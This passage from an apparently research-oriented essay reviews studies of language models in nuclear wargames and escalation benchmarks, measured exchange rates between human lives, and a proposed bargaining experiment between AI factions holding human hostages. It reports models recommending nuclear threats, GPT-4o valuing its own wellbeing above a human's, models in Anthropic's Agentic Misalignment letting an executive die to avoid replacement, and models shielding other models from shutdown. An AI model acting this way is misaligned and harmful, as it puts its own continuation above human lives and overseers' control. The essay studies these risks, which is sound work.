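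The models wrote about civilians in different ways. In one game GPT-5.2 planned several low-yield strikes on troops and supply lines while "explicitly avoiding population centers". The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and here it replaced the plan with all-out nuclear war. Claude threatened the enemy's major cities in 64 percent of its games but never attacked them. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in a scenario whose instructions said that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another game it threatened a full launch against the enemy's population centres and wrote, "we either win together or perish together", but this was on the last of 15 turns, too late for the opponent to give in.

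Most of these passages concern the enemy's civilians. We can't tell from GPT-5.2's care in choosing targets how it would respond to a threat against its own side's people. Gemini's line about perishing together does suggest a willingness to lose its own people, but Gemini was playing a leader described in his profile as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

Gemini also treated unpredictability as an asset, mentioning it as a strategy on 29 percent of its turns. It won only 4 of its 12 games against other models, the worst record of the three. This fits McManus's finding that a strong reputation for madness tends to backfire on human leaders, although 12 games are too few to establish much.

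### Advice to nine nuclear powers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more answers in a much simpler setting. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis or war. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries involved and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named government to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

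The share of escalation answers that involved nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers on the benchmark but used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each game has many turns on which a model can use nuclear weapons. Still, the difference suggests that an opponent, a deadline and a score that rewards escalation can affect a model's choices more than any fixed attitude it has towards them.

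The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with agreement rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that followed such advice would be unpredictable without pretending to be, and its opponents could learn very little about its resolve from a single decision.

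### Why North Korea stands out

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The table shows the percentage of escalation answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, averaged across all eight models, and for the two that differed most over North Korea.

| Government advised | All models | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1 | 55.0 | 13.8 |
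| Pakistan | 19.9 | 34.6 | 16.2 |
| Russia | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.8 |
| France | 16.8 | 26.6 | 14.1 |
| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 22.4 | 9.9 |
| China | 12.3 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| India | 11.2 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Israel | 11.2 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| United States | 9.6 | 12.6 | 8.2 |

Strategy could explain much of this. North Korea's conventional forces are weak compared with those of its likely enemies, so it has more reason than the United States to rely on nuclear threats. Pakistan, which comes second, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by India. China and India, which both have fairly low rates, have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a small sample of answers and found that a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise.

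But the models may also have learned the common picture of North Korea's rulers as reckless. The prompts asked what North Korea should do, but a model trained on decades of news reports might instead predict what North Korea would do. Models' nuclear advice can change even when the strategic situation doesn't. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

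GLM recommended nuclear options to North Korea four times as often as Claude did. This could mean either that GLM relied more on a stereotype or that it gave more weight to North Korea's military weakness. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because they had no neutral standard or human answers to compare them with.

A further test could separate the two explanations by describing an invented country with North Korea's forces, enemies and doctrine, then giving North Korea's name to a country with American forces. If the high rate followed the name rather than the forces, stereotype would be a better explanation than strategy. I suspect both play a part, because the order of the other countries mostly makes strategic sense but North Korea's lead over Pakistan is very large.

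Even if the models' answers about North Korea reflect only a stereotype, that stereotype might not be that its leaders don't mind their people dying. It could instead be that they judge risk badly or have a lot to lose by backing down. Kennedy assumed in 1963 that China's leaders didn't mind their people dying, but the benchmark can't show whether the models' answers rest on the same assumption about North Korea.

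### Putting an exchange rate on lives

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure directly what models value in *Utility Engineering* (2025). As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the method, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that each outcome has an average value, μ, and some random variation around it, σ. The chance of choosing outcome X over outcome Y is then

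P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in value into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined variation, the model chooses the higher-valued outcome about 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices. They also estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The second comparison is more relevant to an AI faction because it sets a human life against something the system might want for itself.

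The exchange rates are easy to misread. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N, as a ln N + b, where a is how strongly the model responds to numbers and b reflects how much it favours that country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so even a slight preference produces an enormous ratio when a is small.

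Suppose two models each have to save one person from either of two countries, and both choose the first country 60 percent of the time. The exchange rate is the number of people from the second country that a model treats as equal to one person from the first. If the first model would save ten people rather than one from the same country about 87 percent of the time, its exchange rate is about 1.6. If the second would save the ten only 59 percent of the time, its exchange rate is about 12. The second model has no stronger preference between the countries, but its choices depend less on how many people die. So a ratio of ten to one doesn't necessarily mean that a model values one person ten times as much as another.

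With a logarithmic curve, an opponent would also gain much less by threatening more people. In the deterrence inequality, each additional million deaths adds the same loss. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds only as much loss as going from 1 million to 10 million.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such values stay the same when a model does different tasks. They gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models mostly ranked the broad kinds of outcome in the same order, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, which would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one. Choices about harm and self-preservation were among the more sensitive to context.

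Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held across seven languages and different wordings, but in those checks the model was still answering a question with no surrounding context. The results from Trhlik and colleagues make it hard to treat any particular ratio as a fixed property of a model. Models may still have real preferences between lives, since the typical change Trhlik and colleagues found wouldn't reverse a ten-to-one ratio. But an AI system in a conflict would be working in a very different context from a questionnaire.

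### Choices that cost a life

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested what models would do when a person's survival conflicted with their own. The models worked for a fictional company where an executive who planned to replace them was in mortal danger. Most of the models took an action that led to the executive's death in at least some runs.

This resembles the most useful kind of evidence for judging Mao, because the model accepts a death it can foresee instead of gambling on a war. But Anthropic built the situation to force a conflict, left the models few other options and called the setup extremely contrived. Some models may also have recognised it as fiction. The test shows that models can put a goal ahead of a life in a story, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would treat real people.

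In 2026, researchers also reported that some models act to keep other models from being shut down. This hints that an AI faction might count the loss of fellow systems as part of its direct loss, L.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on one-sided indifference would change only how much one party cares about the hostages. It could reuse the dispute between AI systems A and B over electricity worth 20 to each. A would count harm to the humans as a loss of 0, 50 or 100 in different games, while the prize, the deadline, and what each side could lose in hardware stayed the same. The researchers would tell A that B carries out 30 percent of its threats when A refuses to yield. A should then refuse at 0, refuse at 50 because the expected loss of 15 is less than the electricity is worth, and yield at 100 because the expected loss rises to 30.

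The researchers would also need to vary what they tell B, giving it the truth about A in some games and saying in others that A is indifferent to the people. If B made fewer threats against people when told that A didn't care about them, that would be evidence that feigned indifference can protect hostages. If B made just as many, it might be hostile to the people or might not be reasoning about A's values at all.

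Giving A numbers mainly tests whether it can do arithmetic. A better version would also train some copies of A to protect people in unrelated tasks and, before the bargaining starts, check that they do. It would also include pointless threats, as the surrogate-goal experiments did.

Payne's 21 games would be far too few. Researchers would need about 100 games in each condition to distinguish reliably between a model that yields in 40 percent of games and one that yields in 60 percent. Three levels of concern and two versions of what B believes make six conditions, or about 600 games.

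The most important result would be how many hostages are harmed, because the theory alone doesn't settle whether A's concern would do more to protect or endanger them.
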